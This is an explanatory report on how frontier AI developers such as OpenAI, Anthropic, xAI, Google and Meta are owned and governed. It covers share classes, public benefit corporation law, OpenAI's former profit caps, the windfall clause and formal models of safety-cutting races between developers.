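# Ownership and return-cap structures for frontier AI developers

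## What ownership decides in an AI company

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Training and running these models takes vast amounts of compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and developers pay for much of it with investors' money. Investors normally receive a claim on profits and a say in running the company, but several developers have limited one or both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015, opened a for-profit arm in 2019 that capped what investors could earn, and removed the cap in October 2025. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust with no financial stake that elects most of its directors, and it kept the trust when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have the more familiar combination of uncapped shares and powerful founders.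 People disagree about whether any form of ownership can make such a company careful.

### What a share carries

A share carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights are the claim on profits, dividends and the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights are the power to elect and remove directors and approve major decisions such as a merger. In the simplest company, every share carries the same rights, so a person who supplies a tenth of the money gets a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes.

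A company can depart from those proportions by creating several classes of share in its charter, each with its own mix of voting and economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes both extremes. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same economic rights as the public's shares but almost no votes. The trust's Class T stock carries the right to elect directors but no claim on profits.

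The division of control in a startup usually favours investors. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the standard bargain, in which venture capital firms, which invest in young and risky companies, buy preferred shares that pay out ahead of ordinary ones and insist on board seats. Together, these firms often hold most of the votes, so they can influence who runs the company, how it spends its budget and whether it is sold. An AI startup that accepts these standard terms therefore already has a governance structure centred on investors.

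### What directors do, and for whom

Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than managing the company day to day. The board chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires everyone else. When Anthropic explained why it wanted a trust, it listed the ways directors answer to shareholders: shareholders can elect, remove and sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. Directors don't answer to customers, neighbours or the general public in any of these ways.

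Directors also owe fiduciary duties, legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of the company and its shareholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's version of these duties matters most. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only insofar as doing so serves shareholders' financial interests. Under that rule, a board may hold back a risky AI model because a disaster would bankrupt the company or drive off its customers, but not purely to protect outsiders at the shareholders' expense. In practice the line is blurry, because courts seldom second-guess a board that gives a business reason, and a board that fears a catastrophe can nearly always give one.

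### The legal forms

A nonprofit has no owners with a claim on its profits. Any surplus must go to its stated purpose, and in the United States a state's attorney general can step in if it does not. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, so it relies on gifts, earnings, or a for-profit subsidiary that can sell shares. OpenAI created such a subsidiary.

A return cap limits the total an investor can receive, usually to a multiple of the sum invested. Under a cap of ten times, someone who invests $1 million collects at most $10 million, and any further return goes to someone else, such as a parent charity. The cap changes only economic rights, so the investor may still have votes. The investor also still has a financial incentive to reach the cap.

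A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a wider legal purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on how well it has served the public benefit and the people it affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

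The balancing duty leaves directors wide discretion. They meet it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and those people cannot sue. Only shareholders can, and together they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares first sold at $83, and at that price $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. An investment fund could easily meet that threshold, but it has no obligation to sue on the mission's behalf and could just as easily claim that the board neglected profits.

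The first court ruling on PBC directors' duties came on July 29, 2026, and is described in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC that needed money borrowed it from two existing investors. Converting the debt into shares would raise their stake from about 25 per cent of the company to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. When the board of a conventional company sells control, it must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The judge held that this cannot be the only aim of PBC directors, who must balance shareholders' returns with other interests, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm helped to design Anthropic's trust, read the decision as significant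 protection for PBC boards that are well informed and free of conflicts. The ruling lets a board turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission. But it protected directors who had agreed to a deal that would give two investors most of the company, and a board that wants to favour investors can use the same latitude.

A company can also easily give up PBC status. According to Cooley, Delaware dropped its requirement in 2020 that a supermajority of shareholders approve a conversion into or out of the form. A company that wants its purpose to survive a change of heart among its investors needs a mission lock, a legal arrangement that makes the purpose hard for them to override or change. Usually, a foundation or trust holds a special share or voting right that other shareholders cannot outvote. The holder acts as a mission guardian, someone the investors did not choose who can put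 the mission above their wishes.

The members of a cooperative, who may be its workers, its customers or other organisations, own it together. Each member typically has one vote, regardless of how much money they have put in.

Dual-class shares let a few insiders keep most of the votes while outsiders supply most of the money. Typically, founders hold "supervoting" shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors dislike the practice. In a letter to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, the Council of Institutional Investors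 (CII, 2026) complained that buyers of its public shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew. Like a mission lock, dual-class shares shut investors out of decisions, but they protect whatever the founder wants, which can change.

A company goes public by selling shares to anyone through a stock exchange, usually in an initial public offering (IPO). It must then regularly publish its accounts and risks, but it can raise money from a much larger pool of investors. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 in an IPO that Revell (2026) called a record in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would wait to list until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Listing does not by itself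 give the public control. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, the buyers of its public shares together hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote.

### Why frontier AI strains the usual arrangement

A frontier developer has to pay for compute, or commit to paying, well before it knows what the resulting model will earn, whereas an ordinary software company can start with a few engineers and rent more servers as customers arrive. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and had $4.6 billion of revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases added up to roughly $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power and related infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*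 (2026). That was about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Many of the contracts are binding even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025. Marketplace reports that venture capital alone cannot cover sums that large, so the company has also raised money from big technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Anthropic also relies on outside money, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. By the middle of that year it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Its investors' money mainly backs its purchase commitments. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with advertising revenue, which is one reason the unusual structures have appeared at startups.

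The timing of outside investment matters as much as the amount. The money arrives while founders are still writing the company's rules, and the next round can reopen them. Fan and Nguyen point out that when a startup falls short of its plans, new investors may demand a board of their own choosing in exchange for rescuing it. A developer that must raise money every year or so opens its governance to renegotiation each time.

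The other strain comes from harm to outsiders. Anthropic explains this through externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company and refuse bad terms, but the general public has no contract through which to charge for the risks the company runs. The larger the externalities, the worse shareholder accountability serves outsiders, and AI's could be very large, from threats to national security to threats to humanity as a whole. For example, hospital patients have no say in a developer's hasty release of a model that someone then uses to attack the hospital's computers.

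Anthropic made that argument to explain its own design. It gives a good reason to think that ordinary accountability will neglect outsiders, but no reason to think that a trust, a foundation or a cap will look after them better. A law that made developers pay for the harm they cause would address the same worry. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most daily decisions. The structures are meant for the rare decisions where they do.

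### Who owns the main developers

The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are based on company documents, with details from press reports. The documents are OpenAI's *Our structure*, Anthropic's prospectus and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) from SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* and Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026) describe the founders' supervoting shares at Google and Meta.

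| Developer | Who gets the profits | Who picks the board | Are returns capped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All shareholders in proportion; in October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47% | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director and can replace them at any time | No, not since October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Holders of Class A and Class N shares, among them the public, the founders, Amazon and Google | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, control the election of the rest | No |
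| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, with outsized weight for the founders | No |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Meta's shareholders, with votes concentrated in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | No |
| xAI, within SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, whose Class B shares elect a majority of directors and who also has most of the combined vote | No |

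OpenAI's ownership percentages have probably changed, because the funding described in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) would bring new shares, which reduce every existing holder's stake. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not shrink with its 26 per cent stake, because that power rests on special voting rights. At SpaceX, Musk was due to hold more than 82 per cent of the votes on listing, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Only Class B holders can remove him, so in effect only he can remove himself.

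Now that OpenAI's cap is gone, the last column is the same for every developer, and they differ mainly in who picks the board. The debate over what they ought to do covers more than who picks the board.

### Where the positions part

There are five main positions on ownership. Supporters of return caps would keep private investors but limit their returns, so that extreme profits go to the public and the incentive for reckless growth weakens. Supporters of foundation control would give a charity the decisive votes, because a charity's directors must by law serve its purpose. A third group prefers a trust whose members own nothing in the company and whose main power is to elect directors, which leaves investors their full returns. A fourth would replace investors with workers, users or the public as owners. Defenders of ordinary ownership argue that investors or founders, whose own money and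 reputations are at stake, will govern better than guardians who risk neither. Other people think ownership is the wrong tool and would instead bind every developer, however it is owned, through regulation and liability.

People disagree about three questions concerning these ownership structures. The first is how much capital a developer forgoes, or how much more it pays for capital, when it caps returns or locks its mission. The second is whether mission guardians keep control when they and investors want opposite things and the company's future depends on the outcome. The third is whether investors' returns drive decisions about safety and release, or whether a developer with no investors, facing the same rivals, would release the same models at the same time.

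## The case for capping investors' returns

Among the main developers, only OpenAI has ever capped its investors' returns, so nearly all the practical evidence about caps comes from one company. In theoretical work, researchers at Oxford proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away windfall profits, and another group included that promise in a mathematical model of a race between developers.

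### OpenAI's capped partnership

By early 2019 OpenAI employed about 100 people and expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, far more than it could raise in gifts. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that Altman's answer was to draw on "some of the benefits of capitalism—but not too much". That March OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the proceeds. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners who each agreed in advance to a cap on their returns.

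OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It said this multiple was in proportion to the risks, and it expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds as its research advanced. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

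Suppose an investor paid $1 million for 1 per cent of whatever the partnership distributed, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The cap would start to matter once the partnership had distributed $10 billion, because the investor would then have received the maximum of $100 million.

| Total distributed | 1% share with no cap | What the investor receives | What the nonprofit receives from this stake |
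|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | $9.9 billion |

Below $10 billion, the cap makes no difference. TechCrunch made the same point when OpenAI announced the plan, noting that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the nonprofit saw any of the excess. Above $10 billion, the excess goes to the nonprofit. If every investor had bought on these terms, the group would have paid $100 million, collected $10 billion, and left the other $990 billion of the trillion to the nonprofit.

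The public's share depends on how much money the company raises as well as on the multiple at which investors' returns are capped. If a company raises $100 million capped at 100 times, investors can claim up to $10 billion. If it raises $13 billion capped at seven times, they can claim up to $91 billion, even though the multiple is much lower. OpenAI's funding moved toward larger sums at lower multiples.

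### How the caps grew

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. It was not part of the 100-times round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI simply negotiated each one with the investor, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now". By January 2023 Microsoft's total, including a new commitment of up to $10 billion, had reached $13 billion. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, used documents from that deal to describe the order of payment:

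1. OpenAI's first investors recover their initial capital.
2. Microsoft takes 75 per cent of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft takes 49 per cent until it has earned a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees share another 49 per cent until they have earned about $150 billion.
4. As Microsoft and the others reach their caps, their shares pass to the nonprofit.

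*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), a report on the 2026 trial over OpenAI's restructuring, describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion. That is about seven times the money invested, or eight if Microsoft also got its capital back first, as in Kahn's account. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay off every holder's target. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 per cent of the total. It would receive the residual, or whatever was left over, only after all the targets were met.

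The targets also rose. In January 2023 The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) relayed a report that payouts to investors could grow by 20 per cent a year, and the memo confirmed this for Microsoft, starting in 2025. Four such rises would turn $92 billion into about $191 billion. Schizer pointed out that the rises came at the expense of the nonprofit's residual. If all $275 billion of targets rose by 20 per cent a year and OpenAI paid none of them down, they would total about $985 billion after seven rises. The nonprofit would then receive $15 billion of the first $1 trillion distributed, instead of the $725 billion it would have received under the original targets.

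A cap that rises 20 per cent a year limits investors' returns only if the company's payouts would otherwise exceed it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the terms by saying that the investment could as easily have returned zero. That is a fair reason for a high multiple, since investors who back ten risky ventures need one success to cover nine failures. It is a weaker reason for raising the multiple every year after the investor has accepted the risk.

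Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted the cap from the start. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, she noted that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk, who sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, made a similar point at the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of earlier testimony that a company with capped profits would not break its promise to stay a nonprofit, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is."

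### Who should receive extreme profits

Supporters of caps argue first that unlimited returns would be unfair. If AI becomes productive enough to do much of the world's work, its owners could make far larger profits than any company has, while everyone else bears the risks of its development and perhaps loses their jobs to it. Investors need some return to take part, but not an unlimited one. OpenAI took this position in 2019 when it wrote that most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", should benefit everyone.

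In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues developed a version that any AI company could adopt without changing its ownership. A company would commit, before any firm had a serious prospect of a windfall, to donate a large part of any windfall it earned. They define a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The money could retrain or support people who lose their jobs to automation, and it would spread gains that otherwise go to the relatively few people who own capital. They also expect people with a financial cushion to be less likely to back drastic and destabilising political responses. Each signature would strengthen the norm that companies should develop AI for the common good.

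The formula works like an income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In a world economy of $100 trillion, somewhat smaller than today's, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $100 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they estimate gross world product will be $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the second bracket and $464 billion on the third, for a total of $488 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit.

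A promise to give away part of any extremely large profits costs a company little if it is made early, while such profits are still unlikely and far off. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $649 million in 2010 dollars, discounting future money at 10 per cent a year. They compare this with the $414 million, also in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave away in 2015, more than any other firm that year. This slightly understates how cheap the promise looks, because it compares the promise's total cost with a single year of gifts.

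The low expected cost also supports their legal argument. American courts judge a board's decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable pay when the board granted them, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a windfall promise would likewise be a reasonable gift if its expected cost was low when the board made it. The argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. A developer that signed today would give up much more than a company that signed in 2019, since investors are already paying for the prospect of enormous profits.

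An alternative is to tax the profits and let elected governments spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and they would release a company from its pledge if the pledge and its taxes together became too great a burden. But companies can adopt a pledge without the political majority that a tax requires. A pledge can also send money across borders, which matters a good deal because a tax on a Californian company mostly benefits Americans, while its products may replace workers anywhere.

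O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes the money to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes. OpenAI's cap sent the excess to a single nonprofit to spend as it saw fit. GeekWire reported that Nadella said under cross-examination that he was not aware of any full-time employees at that nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made. The cap limited investors' returns but did not settle how the public would receive the rest.

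O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would escape their promises through loopholes or creative accounting. OpenAI's history suggests that renegotiation is easier. The people who agreed to its caps could loosen them without violating them by negotiating new terms, and the public had no say.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to end the capped structure. More than 30 people, including former employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, then wrote a 25-page letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. In the letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), they objected mainly to moving control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a charity to a business, where AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of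 thinking. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to build it. They also counted the profit caps among the safeguards the public would lose. Less than two weeks before the letter, Fortune reported, twelve former OpenAI employees had asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Musk's lawsuit. Latsonas describes their brief as a plea for the court to take seriously the limits of OpenAI's original nonprofit form.

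The caps support a stronger claim than the windfall clause does. O'Keefe and colleagues ask companies to give away money that would otherwise be their own. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit already owned everything above the caps, so lifting them transferred a possible fortune from a charity to shareholders.

OpenAI replies that the nonprofit received ordinary shares in exchange, 26 per cent of the company when the change took effect, and that this stake pays from the first dollar of profit. Which arrangement is better for the public depends on how large the profits are. On the 2023 targets, before any rises, the nonprofit would have done better under the caps once total distributions passed about $363 billion. After seven annual rises of 20 per cent, that point would have moved to about $1.3 trillion. The case for the caps therefore depends on expecting AI to transform the world economy,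 rather than just be a very good business, and on the caps staying fixed.

### A smaller prize and the motive to race

Supporters also believe that a cap makes a company behave better, because investors whose returns are limited will push less hard to win and accept more delay for the sake of safety. In a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes, Altman said OpenAI never wanted to be "making decisions to benefit shareholders". Two years later the company said publicly that it was worried about a competitive race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. It said it was willing to avoid such a race by merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing.

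The best-known formal treatment of such races is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Four quantities matter here:

- Capability, *c*, is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions.
- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster.
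- The capability gap, Δ, is the difference in *c* between the best team and the second best.
- Enmity, *e*, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

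In a race where all teams know each other's capabilities, the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the runner-up could overtake a leader with a safety of 0.5 by choosing just under 0.2. It would take the risk, because winning would be worth almost 0.2 to it and losing would be worth nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by abandoning safety altogether and making a disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. The race in this example has a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster, even though both teams would prefer a safe race.

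*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise to donate part of the prize, which requires two more quantities. The pledged share, *p* here, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, *d* here, measures how much a team minds the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale from 0 (as good as winning the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

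With a pledge, the winner values a safe victory at 1 − *pd*. It has lost a little, because it likes the causes less than it likes its own profits. The loser values the same outcome at (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) + *p*(1 − *d*), which adds its feelings about the part the winner keeps to its feelings about the donation. Taking one from the other and dividing by what the winner gets gives the effective enmity:

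*e′* = *e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*)

The leader's safety is now Δ divided by *e′*, again with a maximum of 1. In this example, the gap is still 0.3 and enmity is still 1, and donation enmity is 0.2, meaning that both teams quite like the causes. If they pledge half the prize, effective enmity is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and safety is 0.3 / 0.56, or about 0.54. If they pledge 80 per cent, effective enmity drops to 0.2 / 0.84, or about 0.24, which is smaller than the gap, so the leader can be completely safe.

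| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The winner is better off giving away most of its prize, because without the pledge its win would probably have led to disaster. In this case, a pledge of about 74.5 per cent would be enough for full safety, and pledging more would only cost the winner money.

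Bova and colleagues find that companies should often want to sign. In a moderately dangerous race between two firms with an enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Signing becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, with more rivals, stronger enmity or a greater advantage from cutting corners. It usually remains attractive when the firms learn who is ahead, so an early promise is fairly credible. A company so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

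### From the model to one company

Teams in this model take fewer risks only because the gap between winning and losing is narrower, so they mind losing less. Supporters of caps usually describe a different mechanism, so these results do not straightforwardly support OpenAI's cap. A smaller prize does not in itself slow anyone down in the model, because the factor 1 − *pd* shrinks the value of the outcome to the winner and the loser alike, which leaves their choices unchanged.

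For that to happen, the pledge has to cover both the company that might win and the company that might lose. Bova and colleagues design their clause as an assurance contract, which binds nobody until every competitor has signed. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, while Google, its main rival, did not.

If only one company in the example pledges 80 per cent, the result depends on which one. If it is the runner-up, the leader's safety stays at 0.30, because the runner-up still gets nothing from losing. If it is the leader, the leader's safety rises to about 0.83, because the runner-up now sees some good in the leader's victory and has less reason to take risks to overtake it. A cap at a single company could therefore help if that company is ahead and its rivals believe its promise and value the causes it will fund.

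The last condition, that the causes appeal to competitors, is hard to meet. OpenAI's excess profits went to its own nonprofit, which also controlled the company, and a rival might well see that as OpenAI winning twice. If the runner-up minds the donation as much as it minds the leader's victory, with both enmities at 1, safety is only 0.30 even when the leader pledges 80 per cent. An independent fund chosen jointly by several companies would fit the model much better.

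The prize also has to be something a company can give away. Bova and colleagues treat it as divisible and allow that it could represent market share or economic power as well as money. A cap on investors' returns redistributes only the money. The founders of a capped company still get just as much fame, influence over a powerful technology and satisfaction from beating Google.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that one team wins everything. Altman said this had become less likely when he gave his reasons for dropping the cap in May 2025. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, he wrote that a capped structure made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort". If several companies share the market, losing is less terrible even without a pledge, so a pledge has less enmity to remove. But the companies can still compete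 for the lead with each new AI system, and a model of a single race describes that contest poorly.

### Below, near and above the cap

A cap might still change how a single company's investors want it to behave, whatever its rivals do. The investor in the earlier example receives 1 per cent of distributions, up to a ceiling of $100 million. That investor's company might have to choose between a careful release that brings in a guaranteed sum and a hasty one with an even chance of bringing in two and a half times as much or nothing.

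| Careful release pays out | Hasty release pays out, half the time | Uncapped investor expects (careful / hasty) | Capped investor expects (careful / hasty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $8 million / $10 million | $8 million / $10 million |
| $8 billion | $20 billion | $80 million / $100 million | $80 million / $50 million |
| $80 billion | $200 billion | $800 million / $1 billion | $100 million / $50 million |

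When returns are far below the cap, both the capped and uncapped investor prefer the gamble, so the cap has no effect. Near the cap, the capped investor switches to the careful release, because the gamble offers little extra and could lose nearly everything. That preference is even stronger if the careful release would be enough to reach the cap. The capped investor then resembles a lender, who wants the borrower to stay solvent but gains nothing more if it becomes hugely successful.

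This is the best argument that caps encourage caution, but it applies only when a hasty release threatens the company's own income, as in the example. If the release threatened only outsiders, say by helping criminals attack hospitals while subscriptions kept coming in, the capped investor would have no financial reason to object. An investor who has already collected the full $100 million also has nothing left to lose in a disaster, but may still have a vote.

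A fixed cap also makes investors impatient. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $100 million is worth about $62 million today if it arrives in five years and $24 million if it arrives in fifteen. An uncapped investor may be glad to wait while the company grows, but a capped one gains nothing by waiting and would rather the company start selling products soon. OpenAI's cap rose by 20 per cent a year, which removed that pressure because the cap grew faster than the investor's money lost value. But the increases also reduced the nonprofit's share, which a fixed cap would have protected.

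Once OpenAI's investors had all reached their caps, the nonprofit that controlled the company would have collected every further dollar. Unlike ordinary shareholders, its directors could not have kept the money for themselves. But a charity with plans for a trillion dollars has its own reason to want rapid growth, and its directors could tell themselves that every delay harmed the poor or the sick.

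O'Keefe and colleagues avoided a hard ceiling because they wanted signatories always to gain from earning more, and so to have less reason to evade their commitment. Under their brackets, a company keeps at least half of each additional dollar, so its investors would never become indifferent to growth, and the shift towards caution near a cap would mostly disappear. The windfall clause is therefore better suited to sharing profits than to restraining those who pursue them.

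OpenAI never came close to the returns at which its caps could have made it more cautious. Kahn's documents projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022, while the caps were $92 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for other investors. OpenAI still faced the usual fundraising pressures under the cap. GeekWire describes deposition testimony that the goal people inside OpenAI cited most that year was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told employees Microsoft's leaders wanted to see it before they justified the next investment.

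Microsoft could also profit outside any cap, because OpenAI paid to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In the 2019 email questioning the cap, Hood noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft's Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return. To limit what an investor that is also a supplier gains from rapid growth, a cap would have to cover the supply contracts as well as the shares.

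## The case for control by a charitable foundation

OpenAI replaced its profit cap with a large shareholding for its own charity, which also kept the power to choose the company's directors. Supporters of foundation control want a charity to have both the shares and this power. Choosing the directors lets it keep the company to its mission when investors would prefer something else, and the shares give it part of every gain, from the first dollar of profit, to spend on the public.

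Control by a charity is legally attractive because an attorney general can sue the charity's directors if they stray from its purpose, whereas only shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary PBC. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

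The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the charity and the company, made OpenAI's case for it that day in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He argued that the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, nearly all of its money would have come only after investors had collected their targets. Taylor said the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means protecting people and institutions from harm caused by AI.

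### From the charity's board to the release of a model

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit ran the for-profit arm directly, as its general partner. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to make grants. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, then spent months negotiating the terms.

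The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed terms, which OpenAI accepted in return for the state's promise not to oppose the restructuring. The Foundation holds Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models, and a contract between the two organisations gives it the right to approve the company's safety decisions.

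| Decision | What the Foundation can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Appoint all of them | Only while it holds the Class N stock |
| Removing directors | Remove any of them at any time | Other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote |
| Releasing a model | Demand safety measures or halt the release, through its committee | The committee covers safety and security only |
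| Selling the company or changing its mission | Refuse consent | It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Replace the directors who decide | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must agree |

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation's board must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. The directors must therefore ignore the lost profit when they hold back a risky model, and the committee can halt a model even when it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The charter would give the directors a defense against any investor who sued them for neglecting profits in such a decision.

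Outside safety and security, the board still balances the mission against shareholders' financial interests. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign, which had written to the attorneys general that spring, welcomed the safety rule but regretted that it did not clearly extend to other conflicts between money and mission, such as lobbying. Under the old structure, the mission came first in every decision. OpenAI had also reserved control of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, which left open the possibility of never selling it. The new terms contain neither protection.

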